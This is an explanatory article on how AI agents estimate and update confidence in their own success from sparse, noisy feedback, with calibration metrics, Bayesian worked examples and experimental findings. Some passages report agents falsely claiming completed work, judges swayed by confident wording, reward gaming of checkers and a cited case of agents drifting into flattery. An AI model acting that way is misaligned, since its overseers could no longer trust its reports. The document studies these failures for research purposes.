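# How AI agents should revise confidence in their own competence from sparse, noisy feedback

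## What an agent has to judge about itself, and what it has to go on

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools such as a file editor or a command line, reads the results, and repeats this until it stops or someone stops it. Agents now work for hours on a single task, often with nobody following each step, so much depends on the agent's own judgment of how the work is going and whether it is finished. Researchers study this judgment mainly by asking the agent for a probability of success and comparing its answers with what happened.

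*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A software engineer wants an error in a login service fixed and asks a model for the odds of success before any work starts. The model estimates 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message points to the cause. Partway through the work, the estimate is 78%. Another copy of the same model reviews the finished patch, calls it "a correct and complete fix" and estimates 92%. A copy told to look for bugs still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

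The reviewing copies could read the code but not run it, though running code helps less than one might hope. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a real session in which a database migration had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes. The agent edited the code, two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the new code returned early whenever a table already had a composite key, before reaching the step that restores missing indexes, and the two tests did not settle that case.

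The migration was one *attempt*, meaning one run of an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final report. Its *outcome*, whether it achieved the task, was failure. The two tests were a *checker*, meaning anything that judges an attempt, such as a test suite, a user, another model, or the agent itself. The checker's *verdict* was a pass. The share of failed attempts that a checker passes is its *false-pass rate*. An agent's *competence* is its long-run success rate on a stated kind of task with stated tools, since the same model may have quite different success rates with and without the ability to run tests. The agent's estimates of its own competence make up its *self-model*, and the probability it gives when asked is its *stated confidence*.

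### Three questions behind one number

An agent that reports 72% confidence may be answering any of three questions. *Can I do tasks of this kind?* is about competence, the agent's success rate over many attempts. *Will this attempt succeed?* is about a single run, and a good answer should change as the run goes on. *Did it succeed?* comes after the run, when the outcome is fixed and the agent lacks only evidence about it.

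Kaddour and colleagues ask for P(agent succeeds on *t* | *I*), where *t* is the task and *I* is the information the model has at that moment: the task description and the code at the start, part of the work later, and the finished patch at the end. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) similarly distinguish "in-advance" from "after-the-fact" confidence, and argue that in-advance confidence matters most where a failed attempt has serious consequences.

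An agent's chance of success on one attempt can differ from its overall competence, and the size of the difference depends on how much chance affects its results. An agent with 70% competence might solve every task seven times in ten, or it might always solve seven tasks in ten and never solve the other three. In the second case, an agent that recognises the task knows the result before it starts. Real agents fall in between. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 did five identical runs over 32 coding scenarios. It passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16, though the researchers had picked a middling model because its results would vary. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full credit on 40 tasks in every run and never got full credit on five. For that agent on those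 tasks, nearly all the uncertainty about success came from which task it faced, and very little came from variation between attempts.

An agent's confidence can line up with success even when the agent can't tell how its attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that high confidence at some step may go with success because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over. To isolate the agent's sense of how the attempt is going, we have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task at the same step.

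### Why the evidence is thin

While a task runs, the agent usually has only its tools and the conversation to judge its work by. *Learning on the Job* (2026) models the feedback after the task as a single bit, which records whether the final state of the database matches the right answer. In a business, that bit might be a customer confirming that the problem is fixed or a reviewer approving the work.

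Often the agent isn't told even whether its work passed or failed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades delegation by how much the user says after a failed stage of work. The user may explain how to fix it, only point out what is broken, or only say whether the stage passed. At the last level, the user sends the next request without commenting on the previous one, so the agent builds on its own earlier code, including the faults. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent said it had fixed missing database tables, and the user discovered that it hadn't only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. If the user had stopped before restarting the server, the agent would have counted the fix as a success.

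One bit of feedback at the end of a long run also gives little evidence about which steps caused the result. The problem is acute in training. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that spreading one reward evenly over dozens of actions credits and blames steps that had no part in the result. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), training then reinforces useless steps that happened to occur in successful runs and suppresses useful steps that occurred in failed ones. An agent judging its own competence faces the same ambiguity. A failure after sixty steps could mean that it cannot diagnose this sort of bug, or that it diagnosed the bug correctly and then made one bad edit.

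### Why the evidence is noisy

Wrong code can pass a finite set of tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for agents' patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. For 26.8% of these patches, the auditor produced a test that the agent's patch failed and the reference patch passed. Human maintainers also consider more than whether code behaves correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025.

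OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work over details the instructions never mentioned, and others have tests that check too little and pass incomplete work. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks from this benchmark, so they may have counted some correct attempts as failures and some incomplete ones as successes.

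Tests that the agent writes itself are worse, since a misreading of the task can end up in both the code and the test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the suites accepted the correct human implementation in only 30% to 56% of cases. The suites by Anthropic's Fable 5 accepted correct code most often but caught just 13% of the wrong implementations. That 13% comes from only seven code repositories and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. In *FeatureArc*, ten coding agents ended 73.8% of their stages with a passing test of their own. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, about two percentage points more than the 50.4% for all stages.

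Language models can be lenient judges. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, with no further guidance, to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' work reports, it flagged about 60% of the claims the researchers had marked. They also warn that such judges can rely on a confident closing sentence, which an agent will write if it wrongly believes it has finished.

Chance adds noise even when the checker is perfect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and the measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. Each rate was an average over the whole benchmark, so an agent with one result on one task has much weaker evidence.

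### Four places to keep what the agent has learned

An agent that revises its self-model has to store the revision somewhere, and the most immediate place is the context, the text available to the model during a session. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine jobs in a row, keeping the earlier jobs, submissions and results in the context. The models' conclusions about themselves depended on that text. The context is lost when the session ends, so the next session starts with the old estimate.

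With stored memory, the agent or the software around it writes lessons to a file or database and loads them in later sessions, while the model itself stays the same. *Learning on the Job* studies such agents. The later session gets the note without the evidence behind it. Yang and colleagues observe that agents resuming long work in a fresh context depend on what earlier sessions wrote down. If an earlier session marked unfinished work "Done", the next session starts from that incorrect record.

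Training can put the self-model into the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Hathidara did this by rewarding a model when its stated confidence matched the eventual result of the run. The change lasts across sessions, but it stays fixed until someone trains the model again, even if the tools or tasks change.

The record can also sit wholly outside the coding agent, which never reads it, as in *SWE-Trail* (2026), a system for collecting training runs. On one repair task, an agent had failed five times, each time making the same one-line edit without testing it. Software kept the history of those failures. When the pattern came up again in a new run, the software had the agent propose eight possible next actions. One was to run the relevant tests, and that action led to a working fix. Four of five new attempts succeeded. The agent's self-model had not changed, and the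 knowledge of its weakness stayed with whoever ran it. Of the four places a record can sit, only the context is cleared automatically when a session closes.

### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose three agents make the same five attempts, with the same outcomes, and each states its confidence beforehand. The numbers are invented.

| Attempt | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
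| 1 | success | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | failure | 40% | 85% | 45% |
| 3 | failure | 40% | 85% | 15% |
| 4 | success | 40% | 95% | 35% |
| 5 | failure | 40% | 85% | 25% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 0 | +0.49 | 0 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

*Calibration* is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it succeeds. For example, 70% of the attempts it gives 70% confidence should succeed. *Overconfidence* is the average stated confidence minus the success rate. Agent B states 89% confidence on average and succeeds 40% of the time, so its overconfidence is +0.49.

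*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and success rate across different levels of confidence. Attempts are grouped by stated confidence, usually into ten bins of equal width, and each bin's gap is weighted by its share of the attempts. Because the gaps are absolute, overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel out underconfidence in another. Agent B has two attempts at 95%, both successes (a gap of 0.05), and three at 85%, all failures (a gap of 0.85), so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53.

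The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always says 50% gets 0.25.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. Agent C ordered five of them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Its one error was giving attempt 2, which failed, higher confidence than attempt 4, which succeeded.

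Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every attempt the same 40% estimate, so its estimates can't distinguish successes from failures. Agent B's estimates separate the two perfectly but are far too high. B's fault is easier to repair, because anyone with a record of past outcomes can read its 95% as "yes" and its 85% as "no". Relabelling can't help with A's estimates because they are all the same. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled one model's after-the-fact estimates against known outcomes, which reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Such rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it doesn't improve the model's AUROC, which was 0.58 before rescaling, not much better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

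Agent C has the best Brier score, but its calibration error of 0.34 looks bad because the sample is so small. Each of C's five estimates falls in its own bin, and the success rate for a single attempt can only be 0% or 100%, so any estimate between those values shows a gap. Calibration error means little unless each bin has many attempts.

### What the agent does with the number

Barkan and colleagues offered their models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a contract was worth taking at any confidence above 50%. On the five attempts in the table, Agent A would decline every contract and make nothing, Agent B would accept every contract and lose a dollar, and Agent C would accept only the first and make a dollar. A manager who knew B's habits and accepted only the contracts on which B was 95% confident would make two dollars, the most possible. The models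 in the experiment decided much as B would. They chose roughly sensibly given their estimates, but those estimates were too high.

Besides deciding whether to start, the agent has to decide during a run whether the chance that more work will help justifies the time and compute it would take. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after first seeing its own tests pass. In one of the two set-ups they tried, it then submitted the same patch it already had in 80% to 87% of those runs. When the patch stayed the same, the extra commands were mostly wasted if it was right and did not reveal the error if it was wrong. The agent may also verify its work independently, ask the user a question, or hand the task to a person. Choosing which few attempts a person should review takes discrimination, and even B's inflated numbers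 would be good enough for that. Deciding whether an attempt is safe to accept without review also takes calibration, because the 92% on the login patch has to be close to the real chance that the patch is right.

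## How much one result should change an agent's confidence

How much one result should change an agent's confidence depends on how much the agent already knew and how often its checker is wrong. Bayes' rule combines the two by reweighting every possibility according to how likely it made the result.

An agent that knows nothing about its competence at a new kind of task might treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which makes its average estimate 50%. If a checker that never errs reports that the agent's first attempt succeeded, the estimate should rise to 66.7%, because success is nine times as likely at a 90% rate as at a 10% rate, and the higher rates therefore gain weight. If the attempt failed, the estimate should fall to 33.3%.

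Statisticians usually describe a belief about a success rate with a beta distribution, which works like a tally of successes and failures. A uniform belief, which treats every success rate as equally likely, starts the tally at one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Each real result adds one to the tally, and the estimate is the share of successes. One success therefore raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, but if the tally stands at 50 successes and 50 failures, one more success raises it only from 0.500 to 0.505.

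### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures. Even respected test suites can pass that many failures. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. If the stronger tests are right and the original ones rejected no correct work, 37.8% of that agent's attempts had failed. The original tests had passed 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, or 44% of the failures.

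The invented checker passes some failed attempts as well as most successful ones. Under the uniform belief, half of all attempts succeed, so successes that pass make up 0.475 of all attempts (0.5 × 0.95) and failures that pass make up 0.20 (0.5 × 0.40). About 70% of passes are therefore real successes. The agent's estimate would move to 0.667 if it knew it had succeeded and to 0.333 if it knew it had failed. After a pass, the correct estimate is the average of these two values weighted 70 to 30, or 0.568. Only 8% of fail verdicts come from successful attempts, so a fail verdict moves the estimate to 0.359, almost as far as a known failure would.

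The agent also has to judge the attempt it has just finished. If it gave this attempt a 35% chance of success beforehand, the odds were 35 to 65, or 0.54. The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is how many times more probable that verdict is after a success than after a failure. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For a pass the ratio is 0.95/0.40, or 2.4, which raises the chance of success to 56%. For a fail it is 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, which lowers the chance to 4%. The fail is much stronger evidence because this checker hardly ever rejects good work but often accepts bad work. A pass would become much stronger evidence only if the checker accepted bad work less often, since even passing every success would raise the ratio for a pass only from 2.4 to 2.5.

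Other checkers err by rejecting correct work. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran those tests on about 82,000 patches already known to be right or wrong. The tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the right ones, so failing such a test is fairly weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Judges that read the record of an attempt vary as much in the errors they make. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on 292 attempts by web agents, of which 32% had succeeded. The judge Kev-4B recognised 88.0% of the successes, and 65.3% of the attempts it passed were real successes, which implies that it passed about 22% of the failures. A stricter judge, Jev 1.14, passed under 4% of the failures but recognised only 53.3% of the successes.

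| Checker | Passes successes | Passes failures | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail divides the odds by | 35% becomes, after a pass | 35% becomes, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 12 | 56% | 4% |
| Tests by GPT-5.6-sol | 50% | 11% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 70% | 23% |
| Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 26% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 61% | 15% |
| Kev-4B | 88% | 22% | 4.0 | 6.5 | 68% | 8% |
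| Jev 1.14 | 53% | 4% | 15 | 2.1 | 89% | 21% |
| Agent that always reports success | 100% | 100% | 1 | – | 35% | – |

The figures for the two sets of tests are approximate, because some test runs gave no usable result. They also average over different kinds of tasks. In one of the benchmark's three sources, 79% of correct patches passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests, but in another only 34% did, so an agent needs its checker's error rates for the kind of task it is doing.

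The last row of the table matters for agents that keep notes. If an agent reports success regardless of the outcome, its reports have a likelihood ratio of one, and the 35% estimate should not change however many it makes. If the software around the agent instead counts each report as a success, an agent that began with a tally of 7 successes and 13 failures will have an estimate of 0.68 after twenty reports, even though they provide no evidence for the increase. Reports from an agent that sometimes admits failure provide weak evidence. If it reports success after every success and after 80% of failures, a reported success raises the estimate from 35% to 40%.

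A judge's published accuracy is rarely enough to determine how much an agent should change its confidence. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that model judges were right on 76% to 91% of 931 attempts by phone-operating agents. Of the two underlying models they examined closely, one erred mostly by rejecting good attempts and the other mostly by accepting bad ones. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that checked each step raised no false alarms on clean runs when it used a 14-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model it flagged every clean run, so a warning from that version is no reason to think anything went wrong.

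The share of passing patches that are wrong is also easy to mistake for the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. In *SWE-Proof*, 26.8% of passing patches failed the auditor's new tests, which is a figure of the first kind. If 75% of all patches had passed, the false-pass rate would be 45%. If only 40% had passed, it would be 15%.

### Borrowing evidence from other tasks

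An agent that succeeds in two out of two attempts should not conclude that its success rate is 100%. Starting from the uniform belief lowers the estimate to 0.75, which is still far too high if the agent succeeds at only 35% of related tasks. The agent should start from the related tasks instead. Suppose they justify an initial estimate of 0.35 with the weight of 20 attempts, equivalent to 7 successes and 13 failures. Two more successes raise the estimate to 9/22, or 0.41. If the two results are only passes from the invented checker, the estimate rises to 0.37.

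The weight of 20 reflects how much competence varies between kinds of task. For an average *m* and a weight *w*, the variance of competence across kinds is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*w* + 1). A weight of 20 is right when the agent's success rates on different kinds of task typically lie about 10 percentage points from the average. If they typically lie 20 points away, the average is a poorer guide to any one kind, so the weight should be about 5, and two successes should move the estimate to 0.54. Anyone with a record of past attempts can measure this spread.

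Choosing the comparison class is harder. A failed database migration could count against the agent's coding, its database work or its migrations in this particular repository. The narrowest class is the most relevant but has the fewest results. The agent can use all three by starting with its success rate for coding, adjusting that with its record on databases, and adjusting again with its record in the repository. It should choose the classes before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick the ones in which it did well. Sometimes the narrowest class deserves nearly all the weight. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra's success depended almost entirely on which task it faced. When that agent attempts a task again, its earlier result on the same task should largely replace its average across tasks.

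Agents learn most about their own competence from successes at hard tasks and failures at easy ones. Suppose a strong agent would succeed at an easy task 95% of the time and a weak agent 85%. A success multiplies the odds that the agent is strong by only 1.1, while a failure divides them by 3. On a hard task, where the strong agent succeeds 50% of the time and the weak one 10%, a success multiplies the odds by 5 and a failure divides them by 1.8. The difficulty rating should come from outside the agent, for instance from how often other agents succeed at the task. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

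After a change of model or tools, an agent should give its earlier results less weight but not discard them. Suppose an agent succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, then moved to a new model and succeeded in 6 of its next 8. Ignoring the old record gives a success rate of 75%, and counting all of it equally gives 42%. If each old attempt counts as a quarter of a new one, the tally is 9.5 successes in 18, or 53%. The right fraction depends on how much such a change usually affects competence. If there is reason to expect an improvement, the agent should raise the old average as well as reduce its weight. If nothing relevant has changed, it should not discount a result just because it is old. If only the checker has changed, the old attempts are still fully relevant, but their verdicts need to be checked again.

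### Verdicts that repeat each other

Two passes from independent checkers like the invented one would raise a 35% chance of success to 75%. Running the same test suite twice on the same code leaves it at 56%, because the second pass was certain after the first. Most pairs of checks fall between these cases. The likelihood ratio for the second verdict must compare successes with failures only among the attempts the first checker passed. If the second checker would pass 98% of those successes and 90% of those failures, its pass raises the chance only from 56% to 58%.

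Using several models as judges doesn't guarantee independent judgments. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that judges built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B all rated an attempt as less likely to have failed when its wording asserted success, whatever the outcome. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. If three such judges pass an attempt that ends confidently, all three may have reacted to the ending.

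Checks that work in different ways do better. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches that had passed their benchmark tests. Running all the developers' available tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Generated tests designed to find differences in behaviour from the reference patch flagged 260, 215 of which had passed the developers' tests. But a flag was weaker evidence than a failed test. When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

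Repeating the same tasks also makes an agent seem more experienced than it is. Telling a true success rate of 70% from one of 50% takes about 47 independent attempts, for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm (in either direction) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the invented checker judges the attempts, the number rises to about 132, because the pass rates to be told apart are then 78.5% and 67.5%. Five runs at each of ten tasks would not count as 47 independent attempts. For an agent like GPT-6 Astra, whose five runs nearly always agreed, they amount to little more than ten. An agent can revise its estimate before it has 47 results, but it can't treat "I am good at this" as established until it has roughly that many.

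### What verdicts alone cannot show

These calculations assumed that the checker's error rates were known. Often they aren't, and more verdicts from the same checker don't reveal them. If θ is the agent's competence, *s* is the share of successes that the checker passes and *f* is its false-pass rate, then the pass rate is *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ). The pass rate can be observed, but the three quantities that determine it are unknown. Suppose an agent passes 67.5% of the time over thousands of attempts, and the checker passes 95% of successes. The agent's competence is 68% if the false-pass rate is 10%, 50% if it is 40%, and 21% if it is 60%. Economists call this an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

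An agent in this position should become more suspicious of its checker as passes accumulate. Suppose the agent starts with the uniform belief about its competence and thinks the checker is equally likely to be strict, with a false-pass rate of 10%, or lenient, with a rate of 70%. After ten passes in ten attempts, the probability that the checker is lenient rises to 77%, because a lenient checker makes such a run more likely. The agent's estimate of its competence also rises, but only to 0.76, compared with 0.92 if the checker were perfect.

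Easy tasks create the same confusion, because a weak agent on easy tasks can have the same record as a strong agent on hard ones. Evaluators need other evidence to distinguish them. They can measure the checker's false-pass rate by running it on work already known to be wrong, as Lu and colleagues did, and measure difficulty by giving the same tasks to other agents. Without such evidence, training a model on the checker's verdicts rewards it for satisfying the checker, whether or not it does the task.

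### Why hard tasks produce overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy showed that even sound reasoning from noisy evidence leads people to overestimate themselves on hard tasks. They consider a student who has finished a quiz but doesn't yet know the score. The student expected beforehand to get, say, 5 out of 10, and now has a rough impression of how it went. Because the impression is unreliable, the best estimate lies between the expectation and the impression, and the less reliable the impression is, the closer the estimate should stay to the expectation. If both deserve equal weight, a student who scored 1 will guess 3 on average, and one who scored 9 will guess 7. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect.

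In one experiment, 82 participants took 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy, some medium and some hard, and earned money for accurate predictions. Beforehand, they expected to score 5.36 on average.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimate after the quiz | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

The participants learned their true score after every quiz, but their errors did not steadily decline over the 18 rounds. Moore and Healy expected this, because if the errors come from combining a prior with a noisy impression in roughly the right way, there is little for feedback to correct. Their theory does not explain why participants were so sure of their estimates. The ranges that participants considered about 90% certain contained the true score only 73% of the time.

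The pooling recommended above has the same side effect. Consider an agent that starts with an estimate of 35%, weighted as 20 attempts. If its true success rate on one kind of task is 10% and it succeeds in one of ten tries, it will estimate 27%. If its true rate on another kind is 90% and it succeeds in nine of ten tries, it will estimate only 53%. Pooling reduces the average error over all kinds of task, so these errors don't mean the agent reasoned badly. But the agent will look overconfident to a researcher who tests it only on tasks it finds unusually hard.

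Language models show the effect when they answer questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. On average, the models were 34.2% confident of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident of being within twenty years, when the true chance was 92.0%. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the six ordinary chat models. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the chat models.

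These were single questions put to models from 2025 and earlier, and an agent hours into a task has far more evidence to weigh. Still, the result affects how to interpret coding agents' overconfidence on hard benchmarks. If this overconfidence is only the hard–easy effect, the same agents should underestimate themselves on easy tasks and be about right on average across all their work. If they overestimate themselves on easy tasks too, the effect doesn't fully explain their overconfidence.

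### Blaming the world

A learner who is sure of its own ability has to attribute disappointing results to something else. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a person whose output depends on their ability, an outside condition, and an action that should suit that condition. The person is certain of their ability but overestimates it, learns about the condition by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action that looks best at the time.

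In a simplified version with invented numbers, output equals ability plus condition, minus half the distance between the action and the condition. Ability and condition are both 0, but the person is certain that ability is 1.

1. The person takes action 0, which is correct, expects an output of 1 and keeps getting 0.
2. Since ability is not in question, the condition must be worse than it seemed. A condition of −0.67 would account for the results exactly.
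3. The person changes the action to −0.67 to suit. This is now the wrong action, so output drops to −0.33.
4. The new disappointment implies a condition of −1.11, the action follows, and output drops again.

The process settles at a believed condition of −2 and an output of −1. The person now expects an output of −1, so the results give no reason for doubt. If the action had been fixed at 0, the believed condition would have stopped at −0.67 and output would not have fallen. The damage comes from being free to act on the mistaken belief, and it grows with the importance of the action. If each unit of mismatch lowers output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the believed condition falls to −5 and output to −4. Underconfidence is far less harmful. In the original example, a person certain of an ability of −1 would end with an output of only −0.33, because each wrong adjustment lowers output and so pulls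 their overly optimistic belief about the condition back towards the truth.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to delegation. A manager with an inflated self-image is disappointed by a team's results, decides that the colleagues are weak, takes over more of their work and gets even worse results. The model also predicts that overconfident people will sometimes quit too early. They come to think badly of a task that suits them, give it up, and do the same with the next one. People behave partly as the theory predicts. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the outside condition, and that letting them experiment sometimes made matters worse.

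An AI agent could fall into the same spiral if it held a fixed, inflated view of its own competence, carried its conclusions about the world from task to task, and changed its behaviour because of them. The fixed view is plausible for some models. Barkan and colleagues found that GPT 4.1's predictions of its own success hardly changed after it saw its results, though Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident. Carrying conclusions between tasks requires stored memory. An agent that begins each session afresh cannot build up distrust of its tools from one session to the next, but one that has written "the test suite here is unreliable" in its notes may stop running the tests, deliver worse code and blame the repository for further failures. This sequence is conjecture, as the evidence for the full spiral comes from people and the work on AI agents is so far mainly theoretical. *Epistemic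 Traps* (2026), for example, uses the same kind of equilibrium to argue that an agent with mistaken beliefs may settle into flattering its users even where honesty would bring more reward.

Blaming the wrong cause is also harmless for some decisions. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the person ends up acting correctly when the best action depends only on ability and condition combined. This is often true for an agent deciding whether to accept a task. It needs to know its chance of success, but not whether a 40% chance reflects its own weakness or a bad test suite. The cause matters when the agent chooses between doing the work itself and delegating it, or between fixing its code and overriding the test.

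Dropping the fixed belief doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study a learner that has the right model of its situation and no fixed beliefs about anything in it. A firm's sales are a baseline plus a return on advertising, and the firm uses its sales figures to learn both. To tell them apart, it has to vary its advertising. As the firm grows surer, it varies its spending less and so learns less from its sales, which leads it to vary its spending even less. Under fairly general conditions, learning stops before the firm reaches the truth. The paper reports a simulation of 2,000 such firms, all starting from the same beliefs, centred on the correct values. After 5,000 periods, 56% overrated their own baseline and 44% underrated it, and the difference between the two groups was due only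 to luck. The result applies to software that always picks the action that looks best, and Kaji and colleagues name AI agents among their examples. But it assumes a simple linear world and a choice that can vary by tiny amounts, unlike most decisions in a coding task.

In both models, the learner stays wrong because it stops doing the things that would reveal the error. Heidhues and colleagues note that if the overconfident person had to keep returning to two different actions on dates set in advance, the results would eventually contradict the person's beliefs. An AI agent's operator can set such a schedule, having the agent attempt some tasks with the tools it distrusts and some without them, delegate some work it would otherwise do itself, and verify the outcomes by a method it did not choose.

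## How well agents predict success before, during and after an attempt

Agents overestimate their chances of success at every stage of an attempt in almost every study that collected their estimates. How well those estimates distinguish successes from failures varies much more. On hard coding tasks, they do so only weakly before the work begins and no better after it ends. On web research tasks, they do so poorly until the last step, when they become good at it.

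### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of the 1,140 short Python tasks in BigCodeBench in a single try. The models attempted the tasks separately. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", but every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were better than chance at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, which could have let a reasoning model work out the whole solution before giving an estimate, so the experiment covers only quick judgments.

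Kaddour and colleagues studied much larger tasks. A typical SWE-bench Pro task changes 107 lines across four files, and each attempt could run for about 15 minutes. A second copy of the model, which could read files but not run the code, estimated the chance of success. The table covers their 100 tasks from start to finish. Each cell gives the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
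|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, reviewing the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

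Before attempting the tasks, all three models expected at least twice as many successes as they got. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another. Asking several models did not help. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

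The tasks contain more information than these estimates used. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a task, available before any agent starts on it, and reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose, since that benchmark is easier and the predictor was built to predict outcomes. But it suggests that much of the result is predictable from the task alone.

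Agents look better at predicting success when the tasks differ widely. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as controllers of a simulated household robot. The 100 tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several steps in a fixed order. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that the list would be exactly right. AUROC for these forecasts ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Some of that probably reflects the mix of tasks, since it is easy to tell that waving is easier than finding a mop, cleaning a stain and then sitting down. The probabilities were still far off, with calibration errors from 0.14 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

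### While the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues found that agents' estimates of their own success mostly did not improve during an attempt. They had expected improvement, since an agent that has read the code and run a few commands knows more than it did at the start. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. After every call, the model estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. The researchers told the models that they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates and not on whether they solved the issue.

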